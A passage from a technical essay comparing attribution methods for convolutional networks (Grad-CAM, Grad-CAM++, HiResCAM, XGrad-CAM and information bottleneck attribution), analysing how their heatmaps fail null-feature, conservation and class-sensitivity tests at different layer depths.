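XGrad-CAM's total is the sum of gradient times activation, so its error of 0.051 is the average size of the bias term. Grad-CAM's error of 0.303 combines the bias term with the covariance it discards. The bias accounts for at most 0.051 of that, so the discarded covariance must average at least 25 per cent of the class score in this trained network.

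The errors in the second column look small because they are per channel, in units of the class score. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so an average error of 0.030 adds up to about 15 units, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Ablation-CAM's error is zero by definition, because the method sets each channel's total to the measured drop.

Both errors concern totals, so a method could score zero on both and still highlight the wrong cells, as XGrad-CAM does in the two-cell example.

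### Heat where the network is blind

In the masked VGG-16 that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built, the bottom 54 rows of pixels cannot influence the output, so it allows a direct test of where the heat appears. They made two sets of 100 images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. They made one set by joining two ImageNet photographs of the same class, and the other by asking an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another.

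Their measure takes the square root of the summed squares of the heat in the bottom 54 rows and divides it by the same quantity for the whole map. The correct value is 0. A map with equal heat everywhere would score 49 per cent.

| Method | Joined photographs (%) | Generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
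| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

XGrad-CAM is no better than Grad-CAM, although it conserves the score far more accurately. Three other methods that also use one weight per channel scored between 18.5 and 55.8 per cent. Interpolation cannot be the cause, because HiResCAM's maps are upsampled in the same way and stay blank there.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. Its weights are random, and the linear layer does not use the lower half of the grid. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at every cell whose patch of the image is not completely black, including cells in the lower half.

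This theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment. Its random weights are negative as often as they are positive, so the expected value of every cell is zero before the final ReLU and becomes positive only because the ReLU removes the negative outcomes. The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM's formula keeps the ignored cells at zero, but the experiment shows that the problem persists after training.

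Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*. They compared Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues' method of averaging the gradient at many points between the baseline and the input. If each channel's gradient is the same at every position, Grad-CAM equals Integrated Gradients with a single sample, taken at the input. Otherwise the two differ, and Grad-CAM can violate the dummy axiom.

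Their example is a network that measures how similar two images are by comparing their averaged features. A mask sets the left half of one image's grid to zero, so every cell there is null. Suppose a channel's gradient is $g$ on the right and 0 on the left. Grad-CAM averages these to $g/2$ and uses that value everywhere, so a left cell gets as much heat as a right cell with the same activations.

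Hamilton and colleagues describe the violation as typical when gradients vary, but it does not always occur. With $f = 2A_1 + A_2$, the gradients differ but neither cell is null (unless its activation is zero), so Grad-CAM attributes the wrong amounts without breaking this particular axiom.

### What the original comparison of layers found

Selvaraju and colleagues tried Grad-CAM at earlier layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNets with 18, 50 and 200 layers. In the 200-layer ResNet, the maps separated a cat from a dog at the last convolutional layer and at the other blocks of stage 4. At earlier stages they no longer highlighted the right animal. The other two ResNets behaved similarly.

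This evidence is a set of example pictures, with no score for each layer. Selvaraju and colleagues attributed the decline to the small receptive fields of shallow layers, which respond only to local features that the next layers need. Small receptive fields may explain part of the decline, but they don't explain why the maps got much worse at the boundary between two stages, where the grid changes size.

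Skip connections probably explain this. Within stage 4, they add each block's input to its output, so they carry the final layer's uniform gradient back through the blocks almost unchanged. Averaging changes that part of the gradient little. But the skip connection at the start of the stage contains a 1×1 convolution with stride 2, which uses only one cell in four, so the gradient passing through it is zero at the other three.

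In the original version of ResNet-50, the main branch skips the same cells, so 147 of the 196 cells at the end of stage 3 are null for every image and every class. Grad-CAM still multiplies their activations by the channel weights. If neighbouring cells have similar activations, about three quarters of the heatmap's total is in null cells.

As an explanation of cells, the smooth Grad-CAM map grossly violates the null-feature axiom. It may still describe the image's pixels fairly well, because the pixels under an unused cell also influence the used cells next to it. HiResCAM satisfies the axiom for the unused cells, and its map is a grid of isolated dots. In PyTorch's version, the main branch moves a filter three cells wide in steps of two, which covers every cell, so the gradient is uneven but not zero.

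### Why gradients vary more in earlier layers

Convolutions and average pooling treat all positions alike, so one might expect a ResNet's gradients to stay uniform at earlier layers. ReLUs prevent this. Suppose the head subtracts 2 from each cell, applies a ReLU and adds the results:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 - 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(A_2 - 2).$$

With activations of 3 and 1, the score is 1. The ReLU is on for cell 1 and off for cell 2, so the gradients are again 1 and 0, even though the head applies the same operation to both cells. Cell 2 is null, and Grad-CAM again gives it a quarter of the heat.

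In a real network, the gradient at one cell passes through many ReLUs, and whether each is on or off depends on what is nearby in the image. The further the target layer is from the output, the more ReLUs the gradient passes through.

Averaging can also hide a filter's contribution when the next layer is a convolution with filters wider than one cell, as in VGG-16. Apart from the borders of the grid, every weight in such a filter multiplies every position once, so the average gradient depends on the filter's weights only through their sum. A filter that detects contrast, such as one with weights 1 and −1, has a sum of zero. It therefore adds nothing to the Grad-CAM weight of its input channel, however much the class depends on it. The same cancellation makes the map of $f = A_1 - A_2$ blank, but here it occurs across the whole grid.

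Contrast matters a lot in the early layers, which detect edges and textures. The rule is exact only for the layer directly after the target. In a ResNet-50, the first filter in each block is one cell wide, so the effect arises further into the head and is harder to calculate.

Fu and colleagues did not repeat their measurements at earlier layers, so the amount of covariance that Grad-CAM loses there is unknown.

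### Biases and interactions build up

Even without averaging, the attributions differ from the class score. In the ReLU example, gradient times activation gives cell 1 a value of 3, but removing the cell lowers the score only from 1 to 0. The difference is due to the bias of −2, which $\varepsilon$ contains but the map does not. HiResCAM therefore correctly gives the null cell zero, but gives the other cell three times its actual contribution.

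The formula for $\varepsilon$ adds up the biases of every layer in the head. In a ResNet-50, the head above the final convolutional layer is a single linear layer, while the head above stage 1 also includes 39 convolutions in the main branches and three in the skip connections. Contributions of opposite sign may cancel, so the total need not grow with each added layer, but nothing guarantees that it stays small.

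Interactions between channels cause a separate problem. Suppose two channels each have one cell with activation 2, and $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^1 + A^2 - 3)$. The score is 1. Removing either channel lowers it to 0, so ablation sensitivity requires an attribution of 1 for each. Gradient times activation gives 2 for each. The attributions total 2 under ablation sensitivity and 4 under gradient times activation, and neither total equals the score.

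XGrad-CAM ignores both effects, so Fu and colleagues needed them to be small. They checked five networks at the last spatial layer and found that both were small on average. This was certain in advance for Inception-v3 and ResNet-101, because their simple heads make the interaction term exactly zero and the bias term a single number. The check is informative for AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have heads with three dense layers, but we can learn little from it about a head with 43 layers of weights.

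### Channels that all classes share

Class sensitivity suffers for another reason. A channel in an early layer typically responds to a generic feature, such as a vertical edge, that occurs on both cats and dogs. Suppose such a channel has an activation of 3 at two cells, one on the cat and one on the dog. The cat score depends only on the first cell, and the dog score only on the second. The gradients are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", but both average to 0.5, so Grad-CAM assigns 1.5 to each cell for either class.

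At the final layer, channels are more specialised. One may respond to cat ears and another to dog snouts, so a single weight per channel is enough to separate the animals. At an early layer, most of the information about which edges belong to which class is in the spatial pattern of the gradients, and averaging removes that pattern.

*Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) applies Grad-CAM outside classification, to a network that predicts physical quantities. At stage 1 the map closely follows sharp boundaries in the input, such as the transition between slow and fast flow, and at later stages it becomes coarser. Following these boundaries is not necessarily an error, because the other explanation methods compared also ranked them as the most influential regions.

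Other results show that early layers contain class information. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee et al., 2021) reports class-specific maps even from shallow layers, using channel weights that do not come from averaged gradients. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) compares Grad-CAM maps from five stages of a VGG-16 and finds useful object detail mixed with noise in the shallow ones. Generic channels may therefore still yield a class-specific map, but only if the method recovers the information that distinguishes the classes.

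### Noise, and the case for averaging

Gradients also become less stable in earlier layers. Fu and colleagues note that Grad-CAM and its gradient-based relatives violate continuity, the axiom that nearly identical images must receive nearly identical explanations. The cause is shattered gradients. A tiny change in the image can switch some ReLUs on or off, making the gradient jump even though the class score barely changes. An earlier layer has more ReLUs in the head after it, so this can happen in more places.

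The best argument for averaging gradients is that it reduces noise. If the noise at different cells were independent, averaging over the 3,136 cells of stage 1 would reduce it by a factor of 56. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient keeps all of the noise. As a compromise, *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* sets gradients below a threshold to zero before computing the weights.

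Averaging reduces noise, but that doesn't help if the average measures the wrong thing. Up to a constant factor, the average gradient measures how the class score would change if every cell in the channel rose by the same small amount. At the final layer of a ResNet, this also determines what each cell contributes, but at stage 1 it may reveal very little about any particular cell. Reducing noise by averaging therefore conflicts with satisfying the null-feature axiom, and methods for early layers need another way to do both.

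### Grad-CAM++ and the loss of negative gradients

Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted maps that cover objects more completely, especially when a picture contains several of the same kind. They replaced the average with a weighted sum of positive gradients:

$$\omega^c_k = \sum_{i,j} q^{kc}_{ij}\; \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right), \qquad Y^c = \exp(y^c).$$

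The rest of the method is the same as Grad-CAM, with $\omega^c_k$ as the weight of channel $k$. The coefficients $q$ are meant to measure the importance of individual cells. Their derivation involves second and third derivatives, and the exponential makes these easy to calculate from the ordinary gradient. The final formula simplifies to

$$q^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \dfrac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \displaystyle\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}},$$

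with $q = 0$ where the gradient is zero. The exponential also multiplies every gradient by the same number, $\exp(y^c)$, which disappears when software rescales the map.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found several mistakes in the Grad-CAM++ derivation. It starts from one equation per class but has an unknown for every cell of every channel, so infinitely many solutions exist. It also treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. They compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$.

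The Grad-CAM++ coefficients matter little in practice. At the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, most of them were between 0.48 and 0.53 for a sample image, because the second term in the denominator was small compared with 2. They also clustered around one half across 10,000 images. But when the denominator was close to zero, individual values reached −1,398,101 and 559,241, and Lerma and Lucas could see no justification for them. Apart from these outliers, Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. Lerma and Lucas tested only the last convolutional layer, so the coefficients may be less uniform at other layers.

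Grad-CAM++ has a conservation error "far above 1" because it adds up the positive gradients without dividing by the number of cells, which makes its totals dozens of times too large on a typical grid. Rescaling removes that factor, but the error in the map's pattern is more serious.

In the earlier 2 × 2 example with a ResNet-style head, the top-right cell is null only because channel 2 cancels channel 1. Grad-CAM++ gives channel 2 a weight of zero, so this null cell gets a third of the maximum heat.

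Class sensitivity weakens in the same way. Suppose one channel detects fur and another detects dog snouts. A cell on a cat has activations of 4 for fur and 0 for snouts, and a cell on a dog has 4 for both. The cat score gives fur a weight of 1 and snouts a weight of −1. Apart from a constant factor, Grad-CAM's map for "cat" is 4 on the cat and 0 on the dog. Grad-CAM++ ignores the snout channel because its weight is negative, so its map is 4 on both animals.

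The problem should get worse in layers closer to the input. A positive part can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(g) = \tfrac{1}{2}(g + |g|)$, so averaging positive gradients gives half the average gradient plus half the average absolute gradient. The absolute part measures how strongly the class score reacts to a channel, but not in which direction. In early layers, gradients fluctuate around zero and largely cancel in the ordinary average, so the absolute part dominates. Almost every channel then has a positive weight for almost every class. The map approaches a sum of all the channels, which shows edges and texture in the image regardless of the class. Khakzar and colleagues later tested the method stage by stage.

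### Why Grad-CAM++ does well in some tests

Fu and colleagues used human viewers to test class sensitivity at the final layer of VGG-16. They took 100 photographs that each contained objects of two classes, and combined each method's maps with a pixel-level map to show more detail. Five people viewed the combined map for each class and answered whether it highlighted the first class, the second, both or neither. They chose correctly about 71 per cent of the time for Grad-CAM and 70 per cent for XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM, but only 31 per cent for Grad-CAM++. Random guessing among the four answers would give 25 per cent.

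Chattopadhay and colleagues found that restricting Grad-CAM++ to positive gradients was essential to its performance. When they allowed negative gradients and tested it on 2,510 photographs, it performed worse than ordinary Grad-CAM. Lerma and Lucas agree that the restriction explains the advantage of Grad-CAM++ in published comparisons.

The tests measure different things. The comparisons that favour Grad-CAM++ typically darken the low-heat parts of a photograph and check how confident the classifier remains. A map that spreads heat over more of the picture leaves more of it visible, so it can do well without identifying what the class score depends on. Fu and colleagues ran a related test that masked the hottest fifth of the pixels and recorded the relative fall in confidence. Grad-CAM++ scored highest at 0.494, followed by XGrad-CAM at 0.491 and Grad-CAM at 0.469. They point out that most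 ImageNet photographs show objects of only one class, so this test cannot penalise a map for highlighting the wrong class.

Selvaraju and colleagues had already seen this conflict. When they let only positive gradients pass backwards through the ReLUs, their localisation error fell slightly, from 59.65 to 59.14 per cent, but the maps separated the classes less well. Using the absolute values of the gradients lowered the error further, to 58.19 per cent, so discarding the sign of the gradient can look like an improvement on pictures with a single object.

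## Information bottleneck attribution at different depths

IBA treats each unit of the target layer (one channel at one cell) separately, so it avoids Grad-CAM's error of averaging gradients over space. It replaces part of a unit's activation with noise and checks whether the prediction stays the same, rather than measuring how sensitive the class score is to that unit. Expressing the result in bits requires assumptions about how activations vary from image to image, and these assumptions are less realistic in early layers.

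### How IBA computes a map

Let $R_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ for the image being explained. IBA replaces it with the mixture

$$Z_i = \lambda_i R_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise and $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda_i = 1$ the activation passes through unchanged, and at $\lambda_i = 0$ only noise remains. The noise has the same mean and variance as the unit has across many images, so the head receives values of a normal size even when they contain nothing about the picture. The documentation of the IBA software library recommends estimating both from about 10,000 images.

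IBA then looks for the values of $\lambda$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(c \mid Z) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small if the network still predicts class $c$. The second is the information loss $\mathcal{L}_I$, summed over all units and multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Schulz and colleagues set $\beta = 10/k$, where $k$ is the number of units in the layer, so the second term is ten times the average information loss per unit. The network's own weights do not change.

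The procedure for one image is:

1. Start every $\lambda$ at about 0.993, so that the network initially behaves almost as usual.
2. Run ten copies of the image through the network, each with different noise, and compute $\mathcal{L}$.
3. Adjust the $\lambda$ values with Adam, a standard optimiser, and repeat until ten steps are complete.
4. During these steps, blur $\lambda$ across the grid with a bell curve whose standard deviation is one cell.
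5. Calculate how many bits each unit still lets through, add up the channels at each cell, and upsample the result.

Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, adapt this method to models that match images with text. They still mix the features of an intermediate layer with noise, but a small additional network sets the noise strength for each image-text pair.

### What each unit costs

The information cost measures how much the noisy unit differs from pure noise. Let $r$ be the standardised activation, meaning the number of standard deviations by which $R$ differs from the unit's mean. For the image in question, $Z$ follows a bell curve with mean $\lambda r$ and standard deviation $1-\lambda$ on this scale, while pure noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard formula for the divergence between two bell curves gives the cost in nats:

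$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. At $\lambda = 0.5$, an activation at its mean contributes $0.693 + 0.125 - 0.5 = 0.318$ nats (0.46 bits), and one two standard deviations away contributes $0.693 + 0.625 - 0.5 = 0.818$ nats (1.18 bits).

| $\lambda$ | Cost in bits, $r = 0$ | Cost in bits, $r = 2$ |
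|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 0.993 (start) | 6.50 | 9.35 |

Passing on an average activation also adds to the information penalty, because the head's input then indicates that the value is close to average, which pure noise would not. The penalty grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1, so IBA never lets a unit through without noise.

These bits are not contributions to the class score. Two units can matter equally to the prediction and have the same $\lambda$, yet get different heatmap values because one has a more unusual activation. IBA is therefore not designed to satisfy conservation or ablation sensitivity at any layer, and it only makes sense to test it against the null-feature axiom and class sensitivity.

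### Why the cost is an upper bound

Ideally, IBA would use the mutual information $I(R;Z)$, which measures how much the noisy layer reveals about the original one. This requires $P(Z)$, the distribution of the noisy layer over all images, which nobody can calculate for a real network. Schulz and colleagues replace $P(Z)$ with a simple distribution $Q(Z)$, in which the units are independent and each is normally distributed with its usual mean and variance.

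To see what this does, split the logarithm inside the cost:

$$\ln\frac{p(z \mid r)}{q(z)} = \ln\frac{p(z \mid r)}{p(z)} + \ln\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

Averaging over images and noise turns the first term on the right into the mutual information, and the second into the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $P$ and $Q$, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = I(R;Z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big).$$

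A divergence is never negative, so the average penalty is at least as large as the mutual information. This holds for any $Q$, however unrealistic, and therefore at every layer.

The bound holds on average over images, but not necessarily for each image. For a single unit whose activations are actually normally distributed, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for every image, the information estimate averages 0.44 nats and the mutual information is 0.35 nats, as the bound requires. But on an image with $r = 2$, the estimate is 0.82 nats, while that image's contribution to the mutual information is 1.10 nats. A single heat map can therefore understate the information, especially for unusual activations.

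### What zero bits guarantee

According to Schulz and colleagues, if a region has zero bits, the network does not need it for its prediction. This guarantee doesn't depend on the bound. A unit has zero bits only if $\lambda = 0$, and then the head receives noise unrelated to the image. If the prediction still holds, the region was not necessary.

The guarantee holds only if the prediction survives, which depends on $\beta$. In the ResNet-50 tests without the bottleneck, the network predicted the correct class for 76.0 per cent of images. With the bottleneck, the figure was 98.4 per cent at $\beta = 10/k$ and 42.7 per cent at $\beta = 100/k$. At $1000/k$ the optimiser discarded everything, leaving a uniform map and a probability of 0 for the correct class. Users should therefore check the network's output with the bottleneck in place before relying on zeros in the map.

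A feature can also be unnecessary without being null. With $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and both features at 1, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so IBA can save bits by discarding one of them. That feature gets zero bits although it isn't null. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, show this on a chest X-ray. Several lung regions had the highest severity score, but IBA highlighted only two because those two were sufficient for the prediction.

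Finally, the guarantee applies to cells rather than pixels. Schulz and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of monkeys next to a tree, and conclude that the network does not need the tree. They computed the attribution map at conv4_1 of VGG-16, where each cell has a receptive field 60 pixels wide, so cells over a monkey can contain information about nearby parts of the tree.

### Does a null cell get zero bits?

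In theory, IBA satisfies Sensitivity(b) at any layer, however large the head is, if the optimum is exact and there is no blurring. If the head's output does not depend on a cell, changing $\lambda$ there does not affect the cross-entropy. The information term of the loss still rises steadily with $\lambda$, so the loss is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where the cell gets zero bits. This argument does not use the shape of the activations' distribution, so it holds even if $Q$ is inaccurate.

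IBA does not always satisfy the stricter null-feature axiom, because it replaces features with noise, whereas the axiom defines removal as setting them to zero. In the earlier example of $f = x(1-x)$ at $x = 1$, $x$ is null under the stricter axiom. But if $x$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across images, replacing it with noise lowers the output from 0 to −1 on average, so IBA may use bits to keep it.

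Stopping after ten steps causes only a small error for null units. With Adam's standard settings and no blurring, a null unit with an average activation ends at a $\lambda$ of about 0.02 and adds less than a thousandth of a bit. Even 512 such channels add only about 0.4 bits per cell. The early stop may matter more for units that contribute slightly to the prediction, because their final values depend on how far the optimiser got.

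Blurring causes a larger error. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 in one half of the grid and 0 in the other, where all cells are null. After blurring, $\lambda$ is about 0.7 in the last row of the first half and 0.3 in the first row of null cells. With average activations, the method assigns each unit in that null row about 0.15 bits, or 14 per cent as much as its neighbour across the border.

Schulz and colleagues added the blur because maps from an early ResNet-50 layer showed a grid pattern without it. They attribute the grid to pooling and to filters that move in steps of two, which ignore parts of their input, and they treat it as overfitting. As a map of cells, though, the pattern is at least partly correct, since the later layers use some cells more than others. The blur makes the map a better guide to pixels by giving heat to cells that the network ignores.

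### The effect of the softmax

The cross-entropy depends on the probability of a class, which the softmax computes from all class scores. A cell that is null for the cat score can therefore still affect the map for "cat". The usage example in the IBA code repository also uses the softmax.

For example, suppose one cell gives a cat score of 3 and another determines the dog score. The dog cell is 0 in this picture but averages 2 across images. The probability of "cat" is 95 per cent when the dog cell is 0 and 73 per cent when it is 2. IBA's objective therefore favours preserving the information that there is no dog.

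If the picture does contain a dog, replacing the active dog cell with noise makes "cat" more likely, so IBA discards the cell. The same effect raised accuracy in the ResNet-50 tests from 76.0 to 98.4 per cent, because the bottleneck suppressed evidence for other classes in images that the network normally gets wrong. Like Grad-CAM's final ReLU, IBA does not show negative evidence, so a cell with zero bits may still strongly affect the prediction.

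*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025) tested IBA on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, using FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures with removable parts. IBA scored 91.8 for ignoring irrelevant parts, the best of seven methods. But it came second to last, at 71.7, in a test of whether a method assigns body parts to the right class when one bird has parts of two species. The softmax's link between classes could weaken class sensitivity, but it is probably not the main reason for the low score, because a variant of IBA that combines several layers scored 98.2 while also using the cross-entropy.

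### Counting shared information repeatedly

The gap between the average cost and the mutual information has two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, Q_i) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P \,\Big\|\, \prod_i P_i\Big).$$

Here $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the distributions of unit $i$ alone. The first part is large if individual units don't follow their assumed bell curves. The second part measures how much information the units share. Schulz and colleagues consider the bell-curve assumption reasonable and acknowledge that the units are not independent.

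Neighbouring units in an early layer often respond to nearly the same thing. In the extreme case, $n$ units are exact copies of one another. With $\lambda = 0.5$ for all of them, the true mutual information is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+n)$ nats, because each extra copy only helps to average out the noise. IBA charges the full price for every copy:

| Identical units | IBA's average cost (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Ratio |
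|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 3.99 | 1.15 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 28.36 | 2.09 | 13.6 |

In a ResNet-50, 64 cells at stage 1 cover the same area of the image as one cell at stage 4. The optimiser can't avoid the extra information penalty by letting a weak signal through all 64 cells, because lowering $\lambda$ to reduce the penalty also shrinks the signal, and the head can't amplify it again.

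Real units are not exact copies. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the patches of activations that filters read in nine networks. Four convolutions in stage 2 of a ResNet-50 each read 1,152 numbers at a time. The ratios they report imply that 98 per cent of the variation lies in roughly 450 to 970 independent directions, depending on the convolution. The redundancy is clear but far from complete, and it varies even between layers at almost the same depth.

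### When overestimation changes the map

An overestimate does not necessarily distort the map. If IBA overestimated every unit's information tenfold, dividing $\beta$ by ten would give the same $\lambda$ values. Setting $\beta$ to $10/k$, where $k$ is the number of units, already makes part of this correction. A ResNet-50 has 802,816 units at the end of stage 1 and 100,352 at the end of stage 4, so each nat at stage 1 counts an eighth as much in the loss as a nat at stage 4. If an early layer contained eight copies of every unit in a later one, the total information penalty would be the same for both layers.

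The map becomes misleading when some units share much more information than others. For example, a channel that responds to colour takes similar values across many neighbouring cells, while one that responds to fine edges varies more. Suppose region A has nine identical units and region B has four independent ones, all with $\lambda = 0.5$. IBA assigns an average of 3.99 nats to A and 1.77 to B, while A actually provides 1.15 and B 1.39. Both assigned values are valid upper bounds, but they rank A above B even though B provides more information.

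The error can also go the other way. Keeping region A adds a large information penalty, so discarding it reduces the penalty more. A redundant region can therefore receive too much attribution or none, depending on how much the prediction relies on it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that in early layers the optimiser discards useful features because it overestimates the penalty for keeping them. They illustrate this with IBA maps of one photograph at a series of VGG-16 layers, from conv4_1 back to conv1_1, the network's first layer. The network's prediction is based on a broom in the photograph. Towards conv1_1, the information spreads more evenly over the image until the broom no longer stands out, and the maps also highlight a rubbish bin and the edges of the picture.

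One image shows that IBA can fail in an early layer, but not how often it fails or whether overestimation is the cause. A general overestimate has the same effect as setting $\beta$ too high, so a smaller value might restore the broom. The noise itself could also be the cause. At conv1_1, independent noise in every unit looks like static, and the filters of later layers may respond to it as they would to texture. The optimiser may then keep irrelevant areas because replacing them with noise would add static. Measuring the gap between the information term in the loss and the true mutual information at each layer would help to separate these explanations, but it is as hard as calculating $P(Z)$.

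Even the direction of the error is disputed. In the chest X-ray paper, Khakzar and colleagues write that IBA in earlier layers still highlights the regions sufficient for the prediction, but adds others that carry no predictive information. In the broom picture, the important region fades instead. The two papers share several authors and attribute the error to the same approximation. Either outcome can occur if information is shared unevenly, so the theory alone does not predict which one a user will see.

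### Why IBA's default is a middle layer

Schulz and colleagues placed the bottleneck well before the final layer to avoid blurry maps. Their defaults are the last block of stage 2 in ResNet-50 (conv3_4) and the eighth of thirteen convolutional layers in VGG-16 (conv4_1). Both output a 28 × 28 grid with 512 channels.

The original IBA paper reports tuning $\beta$, the learning rate, the number of steps and the amount of blurring, but lists no alternatives for the target layer. It includes example maps for both networks at several depths and values of $\beta$. These show how the maps and the probability of the correct class change, but the paper gives no measure of how correct the maps are at each layer. It therefore shows that IBA performs well at its default layers, but not that these layers are the best ones.

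Schulz and colleagues tested IBA in two main ways. In the first, they used 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which the object's bounding box covers less than a third of the image. For a box with $n$ pixels, they counted how many of the $n$ pixels with the highest attribution were inside it. In the second, they replaced 8 × 8 tiles of the image with a constant value, once from highest attribution to lowest and once in reverse. The score for this test is the area between the two curves of the class probability. Higher is better in both tests.

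| Method | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 | Tiles, ResNet-50 | Tiles, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.565 | 0.555 |
| IBA | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.572 | 0.582 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a finer pixel-level map. With larger tiles of 14 × 14 pixels, it beat IBA on ResNet-50, 0.577 to 0.571.

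IBA's large lead in the box test is hard to interpret, because Grad-CAM used the final convolutional layer and IBA used a middle one. On ResNet-50, IBA's map had sixteen times as many cells as Grad-CAM's, which helps it follow an object's outline. IBA's lead is much smaller in the tile test, which is closer to what the axioms are about.

A map can also score well on the box test when it no longer explains the prediction. With $\beta = 100/k$, fewer than half of the images kept the correct class, so the guarantee about zero bits failed for most of them. The score on ResNet-50 was still 0.574, higher than any competing method's.

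A second version of IBA trains a separate network to predict $\lambda$ for any image. Schulz and colleagues placed it even earlier, at the end of stage 1 in ResNet-50, and its box score fell to 0.484. The method of finding $\lambda$ also changed, so the drop is not clear evidence against early layers. Optimising $\lambda$ separately for each image lets it adapt to that image, while the trained network has to generalise from others.

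### Results from other kinds of networks

In *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*, Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023) used IBA on a network that diagnoses leukaemia from many blood cell images at once. They knew of the advice to use the deepest layer, but tried every convolutional layer of the main image network and got the "best signal" at the third. They do not say how they judged the signal or give results for the other layers. Even the deepest layer they tried was followed by further convolutions and an attention mechanism.

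A test on text provides better evidence because it removes the effect of upsampling. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, 2020) applied IBA to BERT, a twelve-layer language model. BERT keeps one position per token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, so no interpolation is needed. For 1,000 film reviews, they placed the bottleneck after each layer in turn, removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how much the predicted probability fell.

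The best of BERT's twelve layers were 1, 8 and 9. Jiang and colleagues suggest that layer 1 works well because the tokens have not yet mixed, so each position still represents its own word. They link the success of layers 8 and 9 to earlier findings that BERT predicts almost as well when stopped there as it does with all twelve layers. Correlations between neighbouring words may be weaker than those between neighbouring image patches, so the result does not carry over directly to convolutional networks. Still, layer 1 did better than layers 10 to 12, which suggests that IBA's approximation does not always work best in the deepest layers.

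## A test with features generated by the network: null features and class sensitivity at four depths

Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, so it should get worse in earlier layers, while the theory of IBA doesn't predict whether it will. Khakzar and colleagues measured both methods at all four stages of a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Their test needs images in which a region has no effect on a class score, which ordinary photographs cannot guarantee. A bounding box shows where people see the object, but the network may rely on the background. Training a network on artificial shapes gives more control, although the network may still use only part of each shape. Khakzar (2023) points out in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* that pasting in a square of random pixels doesn't work either, because an unfamiliar pattern can change the score by itself. The researchers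 therefore used the network's own responses to determine what the regions look like.

### Building a patch that has no effect

Khakzar and colleagues start with an image of random noise and paste patches of pixels into it. They keep the network's weights fixed and optimise only the pixels inside the patches. "Removing" a patch means putting the noise back. Let $\Phi_t(X_S)$ be the score of class $t$ when the noise image $X$ contains the set of patches $S$.

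Each image in the null-feature test has two patches. The first, $f_a$, must produce a high score for class $a$. The second, $f_{\text{null}}$, must produce a high score for another class $b$ without changing the score of $a$. As the null-feature axiom covers every combination of the other features, this must hold both when $f_a$ is present and when it is absent. The optimiser therefore minimises

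$$\mathcal{L}^b + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{f_a, f_{\text{null}}\}}) - \Phi_a(X_{\{f_a\}})\big)^2 + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{f_{\text{null}}\}}) - \Phi_a(X_{\{\}})\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}^b$ is small when class $b$ scores highly.

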